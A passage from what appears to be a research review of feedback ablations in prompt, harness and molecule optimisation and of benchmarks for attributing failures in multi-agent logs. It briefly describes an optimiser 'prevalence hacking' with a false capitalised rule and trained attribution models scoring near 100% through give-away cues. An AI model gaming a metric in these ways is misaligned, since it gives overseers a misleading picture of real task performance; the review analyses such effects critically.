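For scale, in a database of about 260,000 molecules, the top 10% starts at an average of 7.92 across the six proteins, and the top 0.01% starts at 9.76. So the model could find a good molecule without feedback but needed the full feedback to find an exceptional one.

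The gain over the better-or-worse bit averaged 1.74 but was uneven across proteins. ADRB1 accounts for nearly half of that average, while the gain on CDK2 was only 0.36, well within the variation between runs. Shuffled feedback did worse on average than no feedback, which Lee and colleagues take as confirmation that the method depends on the content of the feedback. But shuffled feedback did better than none on three of the six proteins, and most of the average difference comes from PPARG.

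The condition without feedback also changes the search, because independent proposals can't build on one another. The better-or-worse condition is the cleaner comparison because it keeps the loop, but one bit gives the model less information than a score. With full feedback, the model also receives the numerical score of every earlier molecule, so the ablation never compares text plus a score with a score alone, and some of the 1.74 points may come from the scores. A specialised statistical method that learns from scores and molecular structure averaged 9.46, far above any of the reduced conditions. TextGrad, which uses text but looks only at the latest molecule, reached 7.89.

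The model did respond to the feedback. A language model judge compared new molecules with the true feedback and a scrambled version, and decided which one each molecule followed more closely. It picked the true feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons.

Lee and colleagues also shuffled only part of the feedback, for three of the proteins. The average score fell from 10.14 with none of it shuffled to 8.86 with a quarter shuffled, rose to 9.29 with half, and fell to 7.26 with all of it. They describe this as graceful degradation. Shuffling half the feedback gave better scores than shuffling a quarter on two of the three proteins. It's hard to see why it would, so the differences between the middle values are probably noise. They also write that the search with half the feedback shuffled still exceeded the 99.9th percentile of the database for ADRB1 and PGR, but their figures support this only for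 ADRB1. PGR scored 8.92, below the threshold of 9.26.

They ran no such ablation on prompts. There they compared Feedback Descent as a whole with GEPA, using Agrawal and colleagues' published scores for GEPA:

| Task | Qwen3 8B, Feedback Descent | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, Feedback Descent | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.00 | 62.33 | 68.33 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 38.78 | 38.61 | 54.59 | 52.72 |
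| HoVer | 60.00 | 52.33 | 57.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 90.90 | 91.85 | 85.66 | 94.47 |
| Average | 62.42 | 61.28 | 66.56 | 66.97 |

The two methods perform about equally well, although Feedback Descent has no Pareto front. Its molecule results are weak evidence about prompts, because chemistry software computes that feedback directly from the molecule, while the feedback on prompts starts as a language model's guesses. To compare two prompts, the software sorts the training questions by which prompt answered them correctly. A language model then suggests about 20 explanations for each group, such as a type of question that one prompt handles badly. A statistical test discards explanations that don't fit the results, but its threshold is loose (p < 0.1), so with this many explanations some false ones could easily get through.

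### Raw traces and summaries

Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who both worked on Feedback Descent, also worked on *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how much of the record an optimiser should see. *Meta-Harness* optimises a harness, the code around a language model that determines what the model stores, looks up and reads. A prompt is only one part of a harness.

The optimiser is a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Each harness it has tried has a folder containing the source code, scores and full traces of its runs. The agent searches these files with ordinary command-line tools, decides what went wrong, and writes new harnesses. The software tests them, saves the results in new folders and starts the next round. In the most demanding task, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. A single evaluation in that task could produce up to 10 million tokens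 of records, while earlier text optimisers worked from 100 to 30,000 tokens per step.

In the ablation, the harness had to help a model classify text. The model receives labelled examples one at a time, can save what it learns, and then labels new cases. The three datasets cover criminal charges, diseases and chemical reactions. The search produced 40 harnesses over 20 rounds. The table gives the harnesses' accuracy on the examples used for the search, with two other optimisers at the bottom for comparison.

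| What the optimiser reads | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and code | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores, code and model-written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Scores, code and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Nothing about earlier attempts (best of N) | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| GEPA's feedback | 32.6 | 40.2 |

Raw traces raised the median by more than 15 points. Summaries raised it by 0.3, and the best harness found with them was slightly worse than the best one found without them. Scores and code did no better than independent sampling from the starting harness.

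The summaries were also written feedback, so the gain from traces can't be explained just by their being in writing. Lee and colleagues think the summaries left out details needed for a diagnosis. A harness may save the wrong example early in a run and cause a mistake much later. Someone summarising the run has to decide what is important before anyone has a theory about the fault, so they will probably describe the mistake and leave out the saved example.

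An agent with the files can form a theory and then look for evidence. In a different search, on command-line tasks, the agent's first two harnesses each combined a code repair with prompt changes, and both did worse than the original. The agent suspected the prompt changes, which both harnesses shared, and tested the code repairs separately. It later switched to a safer kind of change, which produced the best harness of that search.

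The 15-point gap has other possible explanations. These particular summaries may have been poor, and a better summariser might have kept the important details. An agent that reads more also does more reasoning, and the experiment limited the number of harnesses but not the number of tokens. The 40 harnesses in a search aren't independent, since a lucky early discovery can improve all the later ones. But it is hard to attribute a gap this large to luck alone when the median harness under one condition was better than the best under the others.

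GEPA's median fell below that of best-of-N sampling, which uses no feedback, although both had the same optimiser model and number of evaluations. The experiment compared whole optimisers, on a task GEPA was not designed for. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA's reflection step works from at most about 8,000 tokens per evaluation. That may be enough to fix a sentence in a prompt but too little to find a fault in a program with a memory.

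Raw traces don't guarantee improvement either. *HERO* tests Meta-Harness on four program-writing benchmarks, with GPT-5 in place of Claude. The resulting harness scored 1.2 and 2.7 points below the starting prompt on two benchmarks, and 1.3 and 3.0 points above it on the other two. Those searches lasted only 4 to 11 rounds. The tasks also called for a single query or function, so the agent may have had less to discover in a long record.

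### Which runs the optimiser reads

HERO's own optimiser works in five rounds. In each round, the software runs the current prompt on a diagnostic set and picks 32 failures and 32 successes at random. For each case, the optimiser model reads the question and the program written in response. For failures, it also reads the type of error and whatever the evaluator reported. It then proposes four revised prompts, which the software tests on separate questions.

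Removing all the cases lowered the average over three runs from 63.6% to 59.2% on BIRD-SQL, a set of database questions. The starting prompt scored 59.4%, so the whole gain disappeared. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 50.1%, losing about half the gain over the starting prompt. Elsewhere *HERO* lists the same default settings at 52.0%, which would make the drop smaller. The optimiser still had the validation results, so this comes close to testing text plus scores against scores alone on an actual prompt. The smaller effect on BigCodeBench may be because its feedback gives only the type of error and hides the expected output.

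Adding more cases did not help much. Eight failures and eight successes were enough to recover about three quarters of the loss on BIRD-SQL, and 64 of each did no better than 32. The optimiser in Meta-Harness did benefit from a very large record, but it could choose what to read, whereas HERO puts all the cases into the input at once.

Including the successes seems to protect answers that were already right. *HERO* counts how many wrong answers the accepted prompts fix for each right answer they break. This ratio averaged 2.10 over four benchmarks with failures and successes, and 1.81 with failures only. (The main text gives slightly different averages.) On BigCodeBench, however, the ratio was slightly better with failures only. Leaving out the successes also halved the number of cases, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the number of cases mattered little.

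Vassilyev and colleagues tested a more direct contrast by running each task several times with the same playbook, so that the critic could often compare a success and a failure on the same task. In the basic loop, the critic reads only a failure. The repeated runs beat the basic loop in seven of eight settings, by 3.3 points on average. Most of that average came from one setting, GPT-5.4 Nano on RewardBench2, where the basic loop lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 62.7%, while the repeated runs raised it to 77.8%. When the critic saw only failures, it kept adding rules that made the model's judgement worse. Seeing right and wrong rankings made under the same rules made it easier to tell which criteria mattered.

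Another kind of extra evidence, a second trace of each task, did not help by itself. The agent repeated the task using a playbook annotated with instructions to cite the rules it was using and point out where it was unsure, and the critic read both traces. Adding the second trace, which should have made credit assignment easier, improved on the basic loop in only three of eight settings and lowered the average by 0.7 points. The test sets have between 150 and 417 items, so a difference of two or three points in any one setting could easily be noise.

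These results also depend on what else is in the optimiser. When Vassilyev and colleagues removed the annotated traces from their full system, accuracy fell in five of the eight settings, by as much as 10 points. Removing the diagnostic form, which had looked very useful on its own, usually lowered accuracy by only a point or two, and in one setting raised it by 12.6 points. An ablation measures how much feedback helps a particular optimiser, and another optimiser may already get the same benefit from a different part. None of the main comparisons by Vassilyev and colleagues includes a version that learns from scores alone.

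The GEPA project has since released a tool for optimising any kind of text, and *optimize_anything* (2026) lists "Side Information" from the evaluator as one of its three key ideas. The ablations suggest that developers who use such an interface should choose this information carefully.

### Where the effect is large, small or absent

The effects below are in each study's own units, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

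| Study | Object optimised | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Two numbers | Slopes added to values | Clear improvement |
| Nie and colleagues | Two numbers | The model's own advice added to values | Smaller improvement |
| He and colleagues | Summarisation prompt | Critiques added, no reasoning step | Large: 37.4 to 43.9 |
| He and colleagues | Summarisation prompt | Critiques added, with a reasoning step | Small: 42.8 to 44.4 |
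| Lee and colleagues, Feedback Descent | Molecules | Full feedback instead of a better-or-worse bit | Large but uneven: 8.17 to 9.91 |
| Lee and colleagues, Meta-Harness | Program code | Summaries added to scores and code | None: 34.6 to 34.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, Meta-Harness | Program code | Raw traces added to scores and code | Large: 34.6 to 50.0 |
| *HERO* | Prompt for database queries | Failures and successes added | The whole gain: 59.2 to 63.6 |
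| *HERO* | Prompt for Python tasks | Failures and successes added | About half the gain: 50.1 to 52.6 |
| Vassilyev and colleagues | Playbook | Fixed form for the diagnosis | 3.5 points on average |
| Vassilyev and colleagues | Playbook | Success and failure on the same task | 3.3 points on average |
| Vassilyev and colleagues | Playbook | Annotated second trace | None on average |

The largest effects, for molecules and program code, came when the feedback contained detailed facts that the optimiser could hardly have worked out from a score. For prompts, the effects are mostly a few points. The 6.5-point effect in *CriSPO* shrinks to 1.6 when the optimiser reasons about the scores it already has, and current optimiser models usually do reason before they answer. The summaries in *Meta-Harness* and the general critiques in *CriSPO* produced no measurable gain, although both were fluent text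 written by a capable model about real outputs.

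## Experiments with wrong or missing feedback

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an optimiser wrong answers to learn from and found no significant harm. If the optimiser improved prompts because its feedback was informative, false feedback should have led to worse prompts.

### The gradient hypothesis

Melcer and colleagues define the gradient hypothesis as the claim that textual feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. TextGrad relies on this assumption when it passes critiques backwards from an output to a prompt. In Melcer and colleagues' own version, one model call comments on the outputs, a second turns the comments into advice about the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. They had planned a different project that assumed the hypothesis was true,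 and tried many variations of that project before checking the hypothesis.

If feedback works like a gradient, three things should follow:

- Wrong labels should hurt. A label is the correct answer attached to a training question, and a neural network trained on wrong labels gets pushed towards wrong answers.
- Long training on a few questions should overfit, so that accuracy keeps rising on those questions while it stalls or falls on new ones.
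- The three calls should beat a single call that reads the same evaluations and rewrites the prompt directly, because the single call skips the chain rule.

### Right, wrong and missing labels

The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role and took test questions from three datasets. GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions, and Multistep Arithmetic has problems with made-up operators. Web of Lies has puzzles in which people accuse each other of lying or vouch for each other. The model has to work out whether each of three people tells the truth. Occasionally this can't be determined, and the correct answer is "unknown".

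Each trial began with a plain prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and made ten updates, each based on three of 30 training questions. In trials without validation, every new prompt replaced the old one, and Melcer and colleagues ran 30 of these trials per configuration. In trials with validation, the software tested three new prompts at each update on 50 other questions and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt. These trials used so many tokens that the researchers ran only five per configuration. The model calls for the paper cost about $42,500 in total.

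To make the labels wrong, the software moved the GPQA answer to the next option, generated a random answer for Web of Lies, and added a random integer between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers. Each question kept the same wrong label throughout. Other trials left out the labels, so the optimiser saw only questions and outputs. Further trials gave the model no data, only an instruction to improve the prompt's "output quality and accuracy".

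The table gives p-values for the trials without validation. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the stated direction, if the change had no real effect. Melcer and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.0125 for the label tests and 0.025 for the last row to allow for multiple comparisons.

| Claim tested | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
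|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels are worse than right ones (three calls) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Wrong labels are worse than right ones (one call) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| No labels are worse than right ones (three calls) | 0.95 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |
| No labels are worse than right ones (one call) | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| Feedback is better than improving the prompt without data | 0.005 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

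Wrong labels did no significant harm on any dataset, but missing labels did on Web of Lies. This is probably because the wrong labels still contained some useful information. Claude often gave up on these puzzles and answered "unknown", but a random answer for three people will usually include a yes or a no. The optimiser could therefore learn from the wrong labels that "unknown" was probably a mistake, which it could not learn without labels.

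Feedback often worked better than rewriting the prompt without data. The main text reports this advantage for Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, though the appendix's p-value for GPQA is also below the significance threshold. Trying to improve the prompt without data raised accuracy over the starting prompt on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, but seems to have lowered it on Web of Lies, where the p-value for an improvement was 0.9995. Rephrasing the prompt made no significant difference on any task.

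The three-call structure significantly beat the single call only on Web of Lies, and only without validation. On arithmetic, the single call may have been better, but the p-value of 0.03 was slightly above the significance threshold of 0.025.

To look for overfitting, Melcer and colleagues extended the training to 100 updates, or ten passes through the 30 training questions, with five trials per dataset. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. When the labels were consistently wrong, the optimised prompts didn't teach the task model the wrong answers either. The optimiser never fitted the training questions closely enough to overfit them, so the lack of overfitting isn't evidence that the prompts generalised unusually well.

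### The Web of Lies prompt

In another set of trials, the evaluations came from a critic model instead of a template containing the label. The critic didn't see the correct answer, and the software used the labels only to improve the critic's prompt. Wrong labels again did no significant harm. One of these trials produced an especially successful prompt for Web of Lies, and Melcer and colleagues traced its origin.

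The prompt had eight sections of advice. They tested each section alone and also removed each one in turn, and found that accuracy depended on the third. That section orders the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This is false, and it arose as follows:

1. In one batch of three puzzles, the task model answered "unknown" for every person.
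2. The critic gave one of these answers a score of 0 and explained that the three people in question, Raymond, Murphy and Sima, all tell the truth. In fact, the puzzle leaves the status of one of them open.
3. The model that commented on the outputs generalised from the critic's evaluations. It wrote that the puzzles have definitive answers, so a solution that seems incomplete is a sign to dig deeper.
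4. The next call recommended that the prompt should strongly emphasise this.
5. The new prompt contained a fairly mild version of the rule. Over the next two updates, the optimiser hardened it into the version in capital letters.

The critic was right to fail the answer, but its explanation was wrong. The resulting rule still raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely the correct answer, and Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, since the prompt gains accuracy on the common answers by losing it on the rare one. Some of the gain may also have come from better deduction, because the same section includes an instruction to test both possibilities for every person before giving up.

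With correct labels, the optimiser usually wrote softer advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice was more accurate, since "unknown" is sometimes right, but the model often only partly followed it and gave up early. The more accurate instruction therefore scored lower than the false one, so an optimiser's success is weak evidence that its diagnosis was correct.

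The trials with this critic also showed an unusually large benefit from validation, so Melcer and colleagues repeated them with one to five new prompts per update. Testing five prompts clearly beat replacing the prompt automatically (p = 0.0014), but testing only one did not (p = 0.44). Validation seems to have helped here mainly by giving the optimiser more chances to find a good prompt, and less by rejecting bad ones.

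### What the tests could have missed

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Melcer and colleagues assumed a large effect, 0.8 times the standard deviation between trials. Under that assumption, each wrong-label test had a power of 0.79 without validation but only 0.12 with it. The tests with validation would miss even a large effect 88% of the time, so they provide almost no evidence that wrong labels are harmless.

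Melcer and colleagues compared evaluations by a critic with evaluations from labels, using a significance threshold of 0.00625 that no comparison of five trials with five could reach. Their permutation test compares the actual division of the results with every other possible division, and ten results can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.0079. On Web of Lies, the comparison for the critic that gave scores from 0 to 100 gave a p-value of exactly 0.0079, which occurs when every trial in one group beats every trial in the other. They describe this as only a possible trend, but the design could not have produced a stronger result.

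The trials without validation are much better evidence. If wrong labels did a lot of damage, several of the six p-values in the table should be close to zero, but none is below 0.2. With three calls, the results lean slightly towards harm on every dataset, which could be chance or a modest effect that 30 trials are too few to detect.

When the validation labels were wrong as well as the training labels, accuracy was significantly lower than with wrong training labels alone in one case, Multistep Arithmetic with three calls (p = 0.024). The comparison was exploratory, with five trials per condition, but an error in the acceptance test would plausibly do more damage than an error in the feedback. A prompt based on bad advice can still work, and correct validation labels will then show that it does.

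The study also used one model and one implementation of the optimiser, with no coding or tool-use tasks. Melcer and colleagues expect that newer models may require a new evaluation. They note that their results, which plateaued after one pass, already contradict those from OPRO, where older models kept improving prompts over many steps. Newer models may write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt, leaving less for later steps to add.

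### Overfitting in later work

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, found prompts that got worse with more training. They start from TextGrad and use GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model. In their example, one update based on a failure raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%. After 12 updates, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The optimiser had kept adding rules for hard cases, and these caused the task model to make errors on easy ones.

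Their remedy is to accept an update only if its gain on hard questions outweighs any loss on a sample of questions that the starting prompt answered correctly. The table shows accuracy with and without this check when GPT-4o is the optimiser model.

| Version | GSM8K (arithmetic) | StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback on correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
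| Feedback on all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback on failures, no check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Feedback on failures, with the check | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Even without the check, the final prompts scored well above the starting point, so the collapse in the example isn't typical of the final results. But the software chose each final prompt by validation score from the whole run, which would hide a late decline. Two differences from Melcer and colleagues' experiment could explain the disagreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much weaker task model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Xu, Li and colleagues' optimiser was shown only failures, which encourages special rules. When Xu, Li and colleagues repeated their main comparison with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, their method still beat TextGrad, by 8 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks. That comparison doesn't show whether prompts for the newer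 models also deteriorate with longer training.

The table also shows that feedback on correct answers, which gives the optimiser no failure to respond to, was useless or slightly harmful by itself. This limits what one can conclude from the finding that wrong labels did no harm, because a wrong label usually makes an answer look like a failure. The optimiser then recommends more care, which often helps.

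A search can overfit when it selects a prompt, even without critiques. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the AIME prompt that Chen's control chose scored 80% on the validation questions and 48% on the test, though harder test questions may explain part of the gap.

### Format and general habits

Melcer and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that the optimiser mostly helps with the general format of a task and with habits that suit most of its questions, such as reasoning step by step, not settling for "unknown", and keeping answers short enough to finish within the length limit. It rarely learns anything from one particular question. They cite earlier studies in which worked examples in prompts often helped about as much with random labels as with correct ones.

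This would explain why a wrong label does little damage. If the Madeira question were labelled with the wrong population, the optimiser model would still have the real question, query and failed search. It could still detect that the query named only the parish and produce an instruction for the query module to name the wider region.

General habits help less in molecule design. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the feedback in Feedback Descent, scores fell because almost everything the model read then described the wrong molecule. General advice about chemistry could not replace facts about which structures bind to a particular protein. The two results are compatible if the harm from wrong feedback depends on how much true information is left and how much of it the task requires.

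Format, in the narrow sense of how an answer is laid out, can't be the whole explanation. Melcer and colleagues kept their formatting instructions fixed, so the optimiser couldn't improve them. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026), which optimises prompts for several cooperating agents, also puts the output format in a part of the prompt that the optimiser can't edit. Its optimiser received either one score for the whole batch or that score plus feedback on each example. The added feedback raised the result from 26.9% to 38.0% on a reviewing task and from 37.8% to 51.1% on simulated insurance underwriting. These gains must come from something other than layout, though they could still come from general habits.

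Missing detail can do more harm for program code. *MoMHa* (2026), which also optimises harnesses, reports much the same pattern as *Meta-Harness*: accuracy on text classification reached 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with summaries added and 57.0% with full traces.

General habits don't help on every task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared successive prompts in optimisation logs from models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. On tasks that require a sequence of small steps, such as evaluating nested lists of operations, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains of about 6 points, and edits that added irrelevant material with losses of about the same size. These were the only two of 60 associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On mathematics, the estimate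 for self-monitoring was slightly negative. The main analysis used logs from MIPROv2, which doesn't read critiques, so an optimiser can add such habits to a prompt without them. However, optimisers often make several edits at once, so these data can't show which one caused a gain.

Newer models may also gain less from general advice because they already reason at length before answering. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried to improve prompts for Qwen3.8 Flash on 190 questions from GPQA Diamond. GEPA made 28 attempts without finding a prompt worth keeping. On a harder set of exam questions, its prompts accumulated rules about chemical notation and physics, but accuracy on new questions didn't improve. Yang and Li conclude that prompt search can repair errors of format and procedure but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

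GPT-6 on a financial analysis task was an exception. GEPA raised its score from 0.70 to 0.89, while a search that chose among fixed prompt components had found no improvement. The paper reports the gain as 0.14, although those two scores differ by 0.19. It attributes about 0.035 of the gain to rules that GEPA had inferred about the grader and the rest to better instructions. The feedback listed scores for each part of the grading scheme, so the optimiser did learn something specific from it here, and wrong feedback might have done real damage.

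### Flipped, scrambled and vague feedback

A wrong label rarely makes a failure look like a success. In *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test by reversing some verdicts of success or failure. Their optimiser improves prompts for an assistant that books hotels, restaurants and trains. A critic comments on each turn of a conversation, and an external evaluator judges whether the conversation succeeded. When they flipped 20% or 40% of the evaluator's verdicts, the assistant did about as well as with accurate ones. When they flipped 60%, the optimiser's performance declined.

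Lin and colleagues think the critic's comments protected the search, because they came from the conversation and didn't depend on the flipped verdicts. The optimiser therefore always had some sound feedback, as it did in Melcer and colleagues' experiments. Each noise level had only four training runs, so a small loss at 40% noise could have gone unnoticed.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used scrambled feedback as a placebo. Two small models wrote test cases for programming problems over three rounds. After each round, the model read which faulty programs each of its tests had caught. The placebo kept the number of programs caught but randomly changed which test had caught which program.

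On 114 problems, real feedback did better than the placebo by 0.13 percentage points with one model and worse by 0.50 with the other. On another 138 problems, it did better by 1.99 and 0.28 points. The 1.99-point lead disappeared when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable tests. They consider the value of the detailed feedback unresolved, not zero. The real feedback also identified the faulty programs only by meaningless codes, so the model could learn that a test had worked but not why. Scrambling a critique that explains the fault would remove much more information.

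If false feedback is harmless, it is probably not because optimiser models ignore it. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) optimised prompts for a model that grades summaries on four criteria, such as fluency and coherence. When the critic had to discuss all four at once, its advice became much more generic, and another model's average rating of how specific the advice was to one criterion fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. The optimiser still followed the advice closely, with ratings of 7.8 to 8.8 for how much of it reached the new prompt.

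Without an acceptance test, optimisation could make the prompts much worse. In one version, the critic handled each criterion separately, but the optimiser rewrote the instructions for all four criteria together. The correlation between the model's grades and human grades fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven updates. With an acceptance test, the prompts stopped getting worse but mostly didn't improve.

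## Tests of whether language models can find the part that failed

Optimiser models follow written advice closely, so it matters how often that advice blames the right part of a program. Research on failure attribution measures this most directly, by having a model read the log of a failed run and name the cause. Most of it studies multi-agent systems, where several language models, called agents, each have their own role and exchange messages while working on one task. An agent corresponds roughly to a module, and a step is one message or action in the log.

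### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 runs, and people designed it in the other 58. According to *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several annotators independently read the logs to find the decisive error, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The decisive error is the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. On the Madeira question, the decisive error is the search query, since the bad summary and the bad answer both followed from it.

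Models were initially poor at identifying the step that failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. The way the task was presented caused some of the difficulty. Ma, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-designed systems from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidelines.

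*AgenTracer* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for this task, and it beat much larger general models of the time by up to 18 points. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5, with no special training, could find the step that failed more often than AgenTracer. The percentages in the table come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). CHIEF and the paper's own method, in the last two rows, turn the log into a graph first.

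| Method | Step, algorithm-built teams | Agent, algorithm-built teams | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 63.7 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
| Opus 5 reading the whole log | 46.4 | 67.2 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 29.3 | 72.4 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Opus 5 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 29.3 | 63.8 |

The best systems name the right agent about 70% of the time, but they find the exact step only about half the time on one part and less than a third of the time on the other. Near misses are common. On the algorithm-built teams, the graph method picked a step within three of the labelled one in 84% of runs.

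Uncertain labels limit how high these scores can go. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-designed runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, but some of the models' apparent errors are probably reasonable disagreements with the labels.

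### Injected errors and give-away cues

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects one error and lets the run continue. *ReCast* (2026), which trains on this benchmark, reports that *Who&When Pro* keeps only the injections that turn success into failure, so the cause is known. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs.

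However, an injected error may be easy to find without understanding why the run failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from this benchmark. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A word-counting classifier that scored each step in isolation found it in all 311. The agent's written reasoning also nearly always stopped after the injected error, so picking the last step with reasoning would give the right answer in 99.7% of runs.

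Xu and Gao trained two models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9. The latter two were therefore doing something closer to real diagnosis, though much less accurately. Without the agent's reasoning, they lost 42 to 46 points, which suggests that an optimiser needs to see a module's reasoning as well as its actions.

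The cues Xu and Gao found are a reason for caution about trained attribution systems. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters together with the code around it. It beat Qwen3.8 Max by 4.4 points at naming the agent at fault on Who&When Pro, and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 14.2 points on TraceElephant, another benchmark. The 4.4-point gain could come partly from similar cues.

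Natural failures bring a different problem, because there may be no step that is clearly to blame. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures by agents that handle airline and retail customers. Only 66 contained an action that had made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the task to a human, and the point where it gave up was labelled as the failure. Always choosing the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, but does little better than chance on failures where replay can confirm a decisive step. An optimiser can still repair a premature stop, for example by adding an instruction to keep going.

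Accuracy also falls as runs get longer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and none was best in every domain. On software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro found the exact step that failed in 17.9% of runs, and Qwen 3.5 in 19.1%. The models were better at detecting that a run had failed, but in prompt search the score already shows that.

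When several parts may be at fault, a metric that gives partial credit can reward a useless diagnosis. On Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name every faulty agent, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on such a metric, while blaming every agent every time scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in only 21% of conversations. Blaming all three modules for the Madeira failure would earn partial credit but would not show which prompt the optimiser should change.

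### Diagnosing a prompt from its errors

After finding the faulty step, which is all these benchmarks require, an optimiser has to work out what in the prompt caused it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, tested whether GPT-4 could do this. Their task models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, are now several generations old.

One study gave every optimiser the same starting prompts and search procedure. On several of the four tasks, a method that only paraphrased the best prompts did about as well as methods that analysed errors. A further test replaced the real errors with fake ones, made by flipping the task model's answers. With Llama 2, prompts based on fake errors did about as well as those based on real errors on three tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth.

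Ma, Wang and colleagues conclude from the critiques that GPT-4 may have been making educated guesses from what it knew about the task, without finding the true causes of the errors. In the fourth task, which was to count the objects in a list, GPT-4 often warned that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This complaint made up 20% of the critiques of Llama 2's real errors, 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 12% for the fake errors. GPT-4 sometimes raised it even when the prompt already contained the rule. From the second round on, more than half of the critiques of a prompt repeated an issue from an earlier round.

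Some of those guesses improved the prompt. Paraphrasing a prompt after one or two rounds of critique usually led to a better result than paraphrasing the original. But the task models often did not follow new instructions, so even a correct diagnosis could fail to raise the score. When the researchers inserted a simple instruction, such as to include the word "Alright", Llama 2 followed it less than half the time in most rounds and GPT-3.5 Turbo less than 30% of the time.

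Current models follow instructions much better, so that last problem has probably shrunk. They may still be making educated guesses, since wrong labels did so little harm with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Graphs, checks and sub-scores

Bakish and colleagues tested how much the layout of the log affects the diagnosis. They grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, then had a model summarise what each group received and produced. The model also linked two groups wherever the later one had reused work from the earlier one and that work was connected with the failure. In the full method, an agent builds this graph of linked groups itself. A second agent starts from a suspected group and follows the links backwards, blaming an earlier group only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there.

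With Opus 5, step accuracy rose from 46.4% on the raw log to 48.8% with grouping, 52.0% with links and 55.2% with the full method. Each increase is three or four runs out of 125, which is weak evidence of which middle version is better. Grouping helped an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, far more, raising its step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%.

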